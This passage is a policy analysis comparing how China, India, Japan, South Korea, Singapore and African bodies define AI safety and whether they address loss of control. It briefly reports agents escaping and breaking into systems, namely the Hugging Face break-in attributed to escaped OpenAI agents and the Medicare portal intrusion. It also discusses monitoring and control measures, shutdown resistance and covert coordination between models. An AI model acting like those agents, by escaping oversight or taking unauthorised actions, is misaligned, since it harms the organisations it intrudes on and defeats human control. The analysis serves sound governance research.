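On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, set out four tasks for AI governance over the next five years. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* ("How to deal with the risk of AI replacing jobs?"), a business report by 周 (2026), gives the fullest account.

Wang promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, along with *anquan* standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. Regulators would allow transition periods and set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision with more room for mistakes. Developers and operators would be encouraged to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. The state would also respond to AI's effects on society, which for Wang included job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and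 emotional dependence on chatbots.

Most of the named harms come from deployment or misuse, and loss of control is not among them. The phrase "whole life cycle" could still matter a great deal, because if the standards apply to training and internal use, they would cover the models that the 2023 rules exempt. Wang gave no date for the standards and no funding figure for testing.

At the same briefing, Wang said there had been several AI *anquan* incidents around the world that year and that a Chinese model had helped in the response to one of them, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Wang may have meant the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The company said escaped OpenAI agents were responsible and that it had used a Chinese model to analyse the break-in. If so, a planning official was using *anquan* for the kind of event that exposed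 the gap between safety and security in Australia.

The other text, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), is an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Most of it concerns obstacles to global AI governance, including slow negotiations, rivalry between states and the gap between rich and poor countries. A passage on risks that cross borders first describes deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It then warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, which it considers more alarming. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that it might even threaten human survival.

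The wording is stark, but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. The author wants shared research on detecting risks and tracing vulnerabilities, red lines, and early-warning and emergency systems. The author also proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The author does not ask any company to slow down or to submit a model for testing. The author also objects to countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI in general.

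### Has the concern reached the top?

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who analysed the second Framework, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November, which suggests the editors stood by it.

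Xi's own remarks are further evidence, apart from the essay, of concern at the top. In July 2026 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked officials to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI, terms close to the names of two of TC260's three classes. Thorbecke suggests that even if officials dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering, they may be concerned because they don't want autonomous machines to weaken the Party's grip on power. That is consistent with CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which describes Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable.

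A sceptic would say that such language commits the government to little until rules and testing follow, and the record on legislation supports this view. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included an AI law, but the next plan left it out. In July 2026 the planning agency promised to speed up the law, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, and it made much the same promise in November. China still had no single national AI law at that point, 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported.

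Work on technical standards also mostly concerns other risks. Later in November the market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, most of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also announced a guideline on the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gives two examples of these risks, deepfakes (a misuse of AI) and model "poisoning" (an attack on the system).

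Companies have recently moved ahead of the rules. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and that Tencent published independent tests of frontier risks with its Hy4 model. These are small steps. One analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of them. The companies may have been anticipating regulation, which would mean the official language has already had some effect, but they also faced pressure from the debate abroad.

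On this evidence, Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously but have not yet made developers test for it. The draft AI law should show whether they intend to. The provisions to look for are a duty to assess models before any public release, which also covers models used only in-house, and a named authority with the power to block a model.

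## Definitions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japanese *anzen* and Korean *anjeon* come from the same Chinese characters as *anquan* but have a narrower meaning. They usually mean safety, and both languages have other words for computer security and national security. India and Singapore write their AI policies in English. Officials in all four countries can therefore choose between "safety" and "security", and all four countries have an AI safety institute. Their governments use "safety" to cover very different things, and only South Korea has imposed legal safety duties on developers of the most advanced models.

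### India: safety for Indian conditions

India's government set up its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that also pays for computing power, datasets and Indian models. IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, describes the institute's job as research on AI governance and new approaches to safety "that are relevant to the developing world".

The institute has a small hub that coordinates projects and spokes (universities, start-ups, companies and other partners) that carry them out. Like the Chinese association, it depends on laboratories that already existed, but the Indian government chooses the subjects by inviting bids on set themes. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported ten themes and eight projects in March 2026. The themes include machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), bias mitigation, privacy tools,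 explainable AI and ways of auditing algorithms. A second call added watermarking, deepfake detection and risk assessment. A study of models that evade shutdown could perhaps qualify as risk assessment, but the government did not request one in either call.

The fullest official account of India's approach is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which a committee wrote for the electronics and IT ministry. Its glossary of 28 terms does not include "AI safety". The closest it comes to a definition is the last of its seven guiding principles, or *sutras*, which calls for safeguards "to minimise risks of harm" and for systems that are robust and resilient. Under the same principle, developers should be environmentally responsible, and smaller models are encouraged.

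The committee wants India to build its own risk framework on "empirical evidence of harm" (Ravindran et al.), because the damage AI does depends on the society that uses it. In a passage on gaps in the law, it gives the example of a model that reads radiology images and could also reveal the sex of a foetus, which would help people get round India's ban on sex selection. A list of AI hazards drawn up in Brussels or Washington would probably leave that out. The committee also singles out women, as the main victims of pornographic deepfakes, and children, whose attention recommendation engines exploit.

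The committee also makes an economic argument against excessive caution, since it sees AI as a route to growth and better public services. It considers a separate AI law unnecessary for now, prefers voluntary measures, and advises regulators to give priority to "real and present harm".

A weakness of this approach is that ranking dangers by recorded harm puts those with few recorded cases near the bottom, however bad the worst case might be. The committee partly guards against this by recommending horizon-scanning, but its action plan leaves that to the long term. A proposed national database of AI incidents might help sooner. The glossary's definition of an incident includes any event in which a system "behaves unpredictably" and could cause harm, so the Medicare break-in would qualify.

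The committee lists loss of control fifth among six main categories of risk, after malicious uses, bias, transparency failures and systemic risks, and before national security. By "systemic" it means risks such as market concentration and geopolitical instability, which differs from both the European and the Australian meanings. In a short section on loss of control, the committee recommends placing people at critical decision points to review or override the system. Where software acts too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automatic limits. Elsewhere it warns that advanced systems might create covert protocols and work together. The remedies suit a trading program better than covert cooperation between systems, because reviewers can't override behaviour that is hidden from them.

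The shorter versions leave out loss of control. The committee's ten-point overview lists malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. When the Press Information Bureau (2025) summarised the Guidelines for the public, its examples were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. The bureau added that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This overstates their power, because the Guidelines are not law and any prohibition would have to come from existing statutes and sector regulators.

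The most important omission is that none of the ten functions Ravindran and colleagues propose for the institute mentions loss of control. They say the institute should analyse "emerging risks", which could include it, but the committee's specific requests are for tools for bias mitigation, fairness testing and explainability, and for forecasts about online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition. The committee also recommends that India "require human oversight" against loss of control, but does not say which agency should impose the requirement.

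### Japan: six elements, then an eleventh test

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 as a coordinating office inside government. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the defence ministry, along with five research and technology bodies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute's staff work in three teams, which cover strategy, evaluation and research, and security. Its scope runs from data to social impact, and it adjusts that scope "flexibly" as the international debate changes.

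Unlike India, Japan has a formal definition of AI safety. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) defines it as a state that combines several protections, "based on the human-centric concept". The definition comes from the government's AI guidelines for business and has six elements.

- Human-centric: AI must not violate rights that the constitution guarantees or that countries recognise internationally, and it should extend people's abilities.
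- Safety: AI should not harm anyone's life, body or property, or damage minds or the environment.
- Fairness: developers should try to remove harmful bias, and should judge whether any bias they cannot remove is acceptable.
- Privacy: developers should protect privacy according to its importance and obey the relevant laws.
- Security: nobody should be able to alter or stop an AI system's behaviour through unauthorised manipulation.
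- Transparency: people should be able to verify how a system works, and developers should give them information where this is necessary and technically possible.

Safety is therefore one of six parts of AI safety. Japanese has separate words for the two, using *AI sēfuti*, borrowed from English, for the umbrella term and *anzensei*, an ordinary Japanese word, for the single element. Security is another of the six, so Japan treats an attack on an AI system as a safety problem. Under this definition, both accidents and crimes can undermine AI safety. The guide is not binding, and the main evaluators are the managers who develop or provide the system.

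Tests based on a definition this wide can still leave a lot out. The 2025 guide grouped its tests under ten headings: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. Some sample tests address misuse, such as whether a chatbot withholds information useful for chemical or biological weapons. But the institute limited the evaluation mainly to a system's "direct impact" on its end users, such as when a chatbot insults them. The Medicare break-in would have fallen outside that limit, because the Australian government was not a user of the agent that entered its portal.

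The Japan AI Safety Institute widened the limit on 7 July 2026, before the break-in became public. The current version of its guide, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), also covers effects on outside networks, databases and other companies' services. Under the guide, evaluators of agents should consider indirect effects as well.

The revision also added an eleventh heading, "observation and control", which applies only to agents. Observation means monitoring the whole system continuously to catch problems such as an agent carrying out procedures it has no authority to run. Control means having a way to stop or correct the agent when that happens. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド 概要* (2026) explains how the staff arrived at this. They sorted more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents by the component involved and by impact, then turned them into sample test questions.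 One question is whether an operator can observe and control an agent that deletes files, raises its own access privileges or starts heavy computations. Another is whether the agent sends harmful requests to outside systems.

This describes loss of control in milder terms, and it is more practical than anything in the Indian Guidelines. In the institute's table, staff link autonomous behaviour to the human-centric, security and transparency elements, but not to safety in the narrow sense. The two sample questions are also better suited to a business agent in use than to a frontier model in training. A company could answer both well without learning whether its model would deceive the people monitoring it.

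Harm from deployment gets less attention. The institute now mentions lost jobs, over-dependence and loneliness among the risks of agents, but leaves the question of how to evaluate effects on society as a whole for further discussion.

Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 largely avoids the vocabulary of AI safety. Its main term is *tekisei*, meaning "proper" or "appropriate", and the law directs the state to ensure proper development and use through measures such as transparency. The Japan AI Safety Institute says in a slide summary that the law treats AI as important to the economy and to national security, and that businesses must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance and advice, but the law sets no fines for ignoring them. Companies therefore have no statutory duty to meet the six-part definition.

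Recent political support for the institute has come from worry about attackers. According to *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, a report on Nippon.com, the cabinet responded to the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks in July 2026 by calling for Japan to work with foreign agencies and AI developers to strengthen the institute's capabilities significantly. The institute has one of the broadest definitions of safety anywhere, but it may therefore grow mainly in its security work.

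### South Korea: a legal duty with a high threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It describes AI safety as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from AI-related risks and society keeps a basis for trusting the technology. As in Japan, the definition covers harm from any cause, whether intended or not.

The Act attaches duties to this idea for any company whose system took more than a set amount of computation to train. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not mention loss of control here, but a company would find it hard to leave it out of an honest risk assessment.

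The government set the computation threshold by decree at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The system must also use the most advanced technology of the day and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry held that no model in Korea or abroad met all three conditions.

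That was surprising because Epoch AI, a research group, had already estimated that training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, took about five times as much computation as the threshold. The ministry may not have relied on outside estimates, which companies rarely confirm, or it may have thought that existing models failed one of the other two conditions. Frontier models released since then have probably used even more computation, so which models the duty covers now depends on how officials interpret "most advanced" and "serious". If they interpret those terms strictly, the duty might not apply to any model.

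The penalties are also small. If a company neglects the safety duty, the ministry can investigate and order it to comply. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

Most companies will encounter the Act through its other rules. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks and have people supervise the system. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Ravindran and colleagues' summary of foreign laws for the Indian government describes the Korean Act in terms of high-impact systems, transparency and moderate fines. It omits the computing threshold, even though that is the part of the Act aimed at the most powerful models.

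The Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. Under the Act, its tasks are to analyse risks, study safety policy, develop evaluation methods, technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safety duty on large systems. The ministry's launch announcement listed the technology's limitations, human misuse and potential loss of control as the risks the institute should address. Of the four countries, South Korea has come closest to explicitly assigning loss of control to a state institute, but it did so in an announcement that a later minister could drop without amending the law.

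### Singapore: trust through testing

Singaporean officials tend to talk about trust where officials elsewhere talk about safety. In 2024, the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute's research covers testing, safe model design, assurance of content such as images and text, and governance.

In this approach, companies earn trust by testing their products and showing the results. AI Verify, a toolkit launched in 2022 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lets a company check its own system against eleven principles, which list safety and security separately. The company runs technical tests, for example on whether a lending model treats different groups fairly, and answers questions about its procedures. It then receives a report that it can show to customers, but the toolkit sets no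 pass mark. Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, is a similar tool for language models, and the Japan AI Safety Institute lists Moonshot among the tools it studied for its own guide.

Voluntary testing works reasonably well for ordinary failures and bias, because a company and its customers both gain from finding them. It is less suited to loss of control, because a bank buying a chatbot has little reason to ask whether the underlying model would resist shutdown, and much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the purchase. IMDA's 2024 framework for generative AI acknowledges this gap and lists research on safety and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) as one of nine areas that need work.

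In January 2026 the government added guidance on agents. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as a framework for "reliable and safe" deployment. Computer Weekly picks out two of the risks it addresses, unauthorised actions and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. IMDA gives organisations four things to do:

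1. Assess the risks beforehand, and limit which tools and data the agent can reach.
2. Make particular people accountable, and decide which actions need human approval.
3. Use technical controls, including tests before launch and monitoring afterwards.
4. Tell users what the agent can do, and train them to use it responsibly.

"Unauthorised action" is a useful category because it does not depend on intent, so it would cover the Medicare break-in as well as the actions of an agent that a criminal had sent.

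The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. It applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, including agents they buy. A developer testing an agent in another country would not be covered, even if the agent got into a computer in Singapore.

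The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities deals with loss of control more directly. More than 100 people, mostly researchers and including some from both the United States and China, took part in the conference behind it, which the Singaporean government hosted in April 2025. The Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas:

- Assessment means measuring how dangerous a system is. It includes studying whether a model could escape human oversight and whether it would tend to try.
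- Development means building systems that reliably do what their designers specify, and checking that they do.
- Control means monitoring systems once they are in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. It includes work on keeping systems correctable.

These areas follow the stages of a system's life and do not separate accidents from attacks. Work on a better monitor counts as control, whether the monitor catches a thief or a misbehaving agent. This prevents proposals from being left out because they fit neither a safety programme nor a security programme. But the Consensus is a research agenda, and it does not commit any ministry or laboratory to do the work.

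### Who has the job

So far, joint testing has covered fewer subjects than the Consensus. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, 2026) reports that Singapore, Japan and South Korea joined Australia and other members of the international network of AI institutes to test agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. These subjects mostly concern misuse and attack, although an agent can also leak a file by accident.

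The Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 list of the network's ten members does not include India, although Ravindran's committee proposed representing India in the network as one of the Indian institute's ten functions. The Indian institute therefore has less opportunity to share work on loss of control with other institutes, and its remit does not require it to start any. In Japan and Singapore, this work is left to the company that builds or deploys an agent, which can decline to do it.

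| | India | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure and bias | Named; a main research theme | Named; sample tests | Legal duties for high-impact AI | Named; voluntary tests |
| Loss of control | Named in the Guidelines | Covered for agents as "observation and control" | Named at the institute's launch; the Act's safety duty is broad enough | Named in the Consensus; agent guidance covers unauthorised actions |
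| Misuse | Named, especially deepfakes | Tests for dangerous or criminal information | Named at the institute's launch; labelling rules | Covered in joint tests on fraud and cyber threats |
| Attack on the system | Listed under "malicious uses" | One of the six elements | Covered only by general duties | Security is one of AI Verify's principles |
| Deployment harm | Exclusion and harm to children | Mentioned; wider social effects left for later | Partly covered by the high-impact rules | Over-reliance on agents |
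| Who must act on loss of control | Nobody named | Developers and providers, voluntarily | Developers of models that meet all three conditions, with the institute's support | Organisations deploying agents, voluntarily |

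## Definitions in Africa

African governments wrote their AI strategies without institutes like those in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, whose staff can work out what "AI safety" means in practice. Readers therefore have to infer its meaning from the texts. Officials mostly use the phrase for harmful uses of AI, such as hacking, spreading false information and spying on citizens. They rarely mention loss of control over AI, and African researchers disagree about how much that matters.

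### One heading in the African Union's strategy

In July 2024, the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Most of the strategy is about using AI for development, but one section is titled "Addressing AI Safety and Security". The section begins with something close to a definition, under which AI systems are safe and secure when "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them", when data does not leak, and when operators quickly find and isolate any breach. This is a definition of computer security, so a medical model that misreads X-rays could fully meet it.

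The next paragraphs go well beyond that limit. The AU warns of misinformation, hate speech, illegal surveillance and violence against women through technology, all of which people can commit with a system that nobody has broken into. It then sorts the threats from generative AI into three groups, citing a British government paper:

- Digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse.
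- Threats to politics and society come from synthetic media that erode trust in government and in democracy.
- Physical threats arise as AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

The section ends with the AU's concerns about war, which include autonomous weapons and AI systems that wrongly predict a conflict. In the section's clearest example of unintended harm, one state might raise its defences because of a false prediction, its neighbours might respond in kind, and each response would seem to confirm the prediction.

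The section therefore uses "security" first for a property of computers and later for peace between states, which is one of the AU's main purposes. The listed contributors include people from the AU's police organisation and its centre for research on terrorism. The section does not mention terrorism, but the threats it describes would cover much of what an armed group could do with AI, including propaganda and attacks on infrastructure.

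Technical standards are harder to find. In the summary, the AU lists fifteen areas for action, and the eleventh is to adopt technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems. The section itself lists five actions:

1. Set up an expert group on how AI affects peace and security.
2. Raise awareness of that subject and build member states' capacity to deal with it.
3. Designate a centre of excellence to analyse risks to digital networks, political systems and critical infrastructure.
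4. Upgrade national cybersecurity strategies.
5. Hold an annual conference on AI safety and security.

None of the five is a technical standard. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) criticize the strategy for putting little emphasis on technical measures such as systems for detecting misinformation. They also report that the AU has appointed a group of experts on AI, peace, security and governance, so the military part of the heading was among the first to have people working on it.

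Elsewhere in the strategy, the AU gives a broader list of risks from AI in Africa, including electricity and water use, bias, loss of privacy, lost jobs, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Many of these are deployment harms. Neither this list nor the safety section includes AI systems that act outside human oversight. The AU comes closest in a passage on earlier African initiatives, where it notes that in 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. The AU did not include this idea in its actions on safety.

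The strategy binds no member state. What it achieves depends on what national governments write into their own policies and laws.

### Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana and Nigeria

Kenya's government has described AI safety in two different ways. One is in its Digital Masterplan for 2022–2032, which, as Segun and colleagues report, called for research on making AI systems reliable and for assurance, before any wide deployment, that they would operate safely, securely and in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". The wording is nearly identical to a passage in the US government's 2016 research plan for AI. This description is mainly about how the system behaves, and "controlled" could be read to cover loss of control.

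The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) includes a table defining twelve key terms, but not "AI safety" or "AI security". The closest entries are "AI governance", which includes risk management and oversight, and "data privacy". In the introduction, the government focuses more on how people use AI than on how the systems behave. It warns against misuse for automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance, and promises a cybersecurity framework, control over national data and ethical oversight.

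The strategy also promised a national AI policy, which could still settle the definition. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that a technical committee, on which Orembo serves, was developing the policy in July 2026.

DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) lists Rwanda with Egypt, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries that have adopted an AI policy. Segun and colleagues write that the Rwandan government wants ethical and safety precautions so that AI benefits citizens and does not harm them. They highlight better data governance and guidelines for public procurement. Procurement gives leverage to a country that buys much of its AI from abroad, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails its tests even if no law gives it power over the developer.

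The evidence for Ghana is older and more limited. In 2023 a minister said the government was working on a framework for AI, which Segun and colleagues describe as a plan to make sure that AI is safe, reliable and accurately used, so safety here is close to reliability. Nigeria's government published a draft strategy in August 2024 with one pillar on responsible and ethical AI and another on governance, but none on safety. Segun and colleagues describe no safety work in Nigeria, although some of their examples of danger come from there, including attacks on army bases that could one day give extremists AI-enabled weapons.

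Existing law helps explain why "safety" so often means cybersecurity or data protection. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and they suggest building AI safety rules on these. Officials asked to make AI safe can start with existing statutes, though enforcement is often weak. No comparable body of law covers AI systems that do something their operators didn't want when there has been no attack or leak of personal data.

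### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's government went further than the others in planning institutions, but then had to start again. The provisional section on safety and security in its 2024 policy framework called for cybersecurity protocols to protect AI systems and for ways to identify and reduce AI risks. When officials briefed Parliament on a fuller draft, the "safety, security and privacy risks" included data misuse, cybersecurity threats, misinformation and deepfakes, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). Most of these risks are forms of misuse or attack.

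The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* appeared in April 2026. The department said it had kept some wording "purposefully open-ended" so that industry and experts could help it find appropriate definitions. It was more definite about the new bodies it proposed, which included a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and a National AI Safety Institute, according to the South African technology news site TechCentral.

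The draft lasted about two weeks. Journalists at News24 found that some of the academic sources in the draft's reference list did not exist, and DLA Piper puts the share at 10% or more. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb describes the fake references as AI hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions by a language model. If so, the policy was withdrawn because of an ordinary AI failure that nobody checked for. The examples in the parliamentary briefing had not included that kind of risk.

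The Cabinet confirmed the withdrawal in June. The reworked policy is supposed to set national standards on "the ethical use of AI" (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). It is due before the Cabinet by March 2027, and public comment will come only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). In late November, officials told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them on the new text (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). The parliamentary committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. South Africa currently has no national AI policy in force, and no current official text provides for its proposed safety institute.

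### What the 26.8% figure counts

Segun and colleagues, who work mainly at African universities and research organisations, read national strategies and the African Union's strategy. They report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

The number comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries that covers 19 subjects. On each subject, the index looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, and work by others such as universities and charities. Of the 41 African countries assessed, 11 (26.8%) had at least one kind of evidence on "safety, accuracy and reliability", and only Kenya had all three.

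A country could count towards this figure because of work outside government, so the figure is not the share of African governments with a safety policy. The share of active governments may have been lower. The researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, before the AU's strategy, Kenya's strategy and both South African texts, so the share today is probably higher. The figure also doesn't measure work on loss of control in particular, because the survey groups safety with accuracy and reliability.

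Segun and colleagues use the word "safety" in more than one way themselves. In a footnote, they follow the engineers' distinction between unintended harm and malicious interference. In the main text, they treat AI safety as covering significant threats to the security of humanity and the environment, whatever the cause. The rest of the paper follows the broader meaning. It sorts risks into three groups taken from the *International AI Safety Report*:

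- Malicious use covers deliberate harm. Altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections, and fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money.
- Malfunction covers unreliable and biased systems. Models trained mainly on Western data may work badly elsewhere, and power failures can interrupt a diagnostic tool while a clinic is using it.
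- Systemic risks come from the wider use of AI. Chatbots threaten the call-centre jobs that Kenya and Ghana have worked to attract, and discarded hardware adds to toxic waste dumps.

Segun and colleagues use the phrase "loss of control" in a heading under malicious use, together with militarisation and abuse. The text below it discusses terrorists who hijack AI-enabled weapons or use open models for propaganda, and private military companies that use AI without oversight. In these cases, control passes from one group of people to another. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase for cases where nobody has control, and counts them as malfunctions. A reader who searched Segun and colleagues' paper for the phrase could easily and mistakenly conclude that it covers those cases.

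In 2025 the same researchers found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa. They proposed one for the whole continent, which would test local models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Getting that computing power is difficult because, by their figures, Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

The finding seems to have held into the second half of 2026. In July, Orembo was still calling for a regional institute under the AU, and South Africa had dropped its plan for a national one along with the draft policy. Academic work has started, and the University of Cape Town now has an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, but a university hub has no official remit to test models for a government.

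### Is the risk in the model or in its surroundings?

Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, thinks that most international work on AI safety measures the wrong thing, or at least too little. She separates two kinds of risk. Model risks depend on what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on what happens when particular institutions use the system on particular people. As she puts it, "risk is relational", so the same model can pass every test in one country and cause harm in another.

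Some of her examples involve software that may work as intended, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that offers no way to appeal its decisions. Others involve errors. An international scientific panel reported in 2026 that machine translation had changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides".

The second step of the argument is that remedies such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments work reasonably well where courts, regulators and journalists can act on what companies disclose. Where those institutions are weak, a company can disclose the same facts without consequence. Orembo adds that few countries in the Global South belong to the network of AI safety institutes (Kenya does), so most have little chance to test imported systems in their own languages.

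The examples support different conclusions. The translation error was a fault in a model that a test in the right language could have caught, so it shows that current tests are too narrow. The welfare system better supports the relational view, because no test of the software would reveal that citizens have no right of appeal. An African institute with good language tests would help with the first problem but do almost nothing about the second, which needs a change in the law.

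Orembo accepts that fears about frontier models are legitimate, but she objects that they take up most of the attention while more ordinary systems are already damaging people's livelihoods.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), by Cecil Abungu and four co-authors, argues for paying attention to frontier models. Segun and colleagues, who include Abungu, cite it when they write that slower adoption does not make AI risks less urgent for Africans, and that weak infrastructure and scarce resources may make the harm worse. The two sides largely agree on the vulnerabilities but differ over which hazards deserve the most work.

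*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) makes the case more fully. It examines whether AI could become misaligned in a specifically African way and considers three possible sources.

The first possible source of misalignment is the training process, which adjusts a model until it scores well on some measure. A model may learn to exploit loopholes in the measure, but the mathematics is the same everywhere. The second is the model's design, but African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else. The third is data. African conditions do differ here, but Ireri and colleagues argue that every dataset is only a partial sample of human behaviour, so a mismatch between training data and real use can occur anywhere. They conclude that Africa probably has no misalignment of its own, but that conditions there may expose faults that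 stay hidden elsewhere. For instance, a model might refuse to help design a toxic agent when asked in English, but comply when asked in a language that was rare in its training data.

This part of the paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. It gives good reason to think that the same kinds of failure can occur everywhere, but little indication of how often they will occur in a given country. A small ministry would need to know that before deciding what to work on first.

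The Medicare break-in is better evidence for their side, because the agent came from abroad and Australia's pace of adopting AI made no difference. Segun and colleagues note that many African government websites have weak defences. An agent could reach one in the same way. A government that defined AI safety only in terms of its own deployments would leave out attacks from abroad.

### A threshold that depends on the size of the economy

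Ireri and colleagues try to bring the two concerns together in a taxonomy of severe risks from frontier AI. The taxonomy is meant to help researchers decide which dangers to test for, and it starts with the question of how much harm counts as severe. The paper compares the thresholds that AI companies and American states have already set.

| Set by | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
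|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's GDP |

The companies' thresholds are so high that they exclude almost any economic disaster in Africa. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of a year's output in Britain, which could borrow and recover, but about 150% in Kenya. Under the 5% rule, damage becomes severe at about $180 billion in Britain, $6.5 billion in Kenya and $41 million in São Tomé and Príncipe. Even California's threshold of $1 billion is more than São Tomé produces in a year.

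Ireri and colleagues describe risk as a combination of a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do damage) and exposure (the people and systems it can reach). To qualify, a risk must also involve harm that is sudden and that would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. They call the second condition amplification.

To see how the tests work, suppose a Kenyan bank asks an AI agent to correct faulty payment records. The agent misinterprets the task and, over a weekend, corrupts the accounts of a mobile payment network that most shops depend on. Trade stalls for weeks, and the country loses $7 billion.

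1. *Outcome.* Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so the loss is 5.4% and passes the threshold. In Britain the same loss would be about 0.2% of GDP and would not.
2. *Pathway.* The hazard is an agent with the power to change records. The vulnerability is that shops have no good alternative network and few engineers can restore the accounts. The exposure is everyone who pays or gets paid through the network.
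3. *Amplification.* If a routine software update could have done the same damage, the case fails this test. It passes only if the loss depended on what the agent could do.
4. *Suddenness.* A weekend is sudden. The same $7 billion lost in small errors over ten years would not count.

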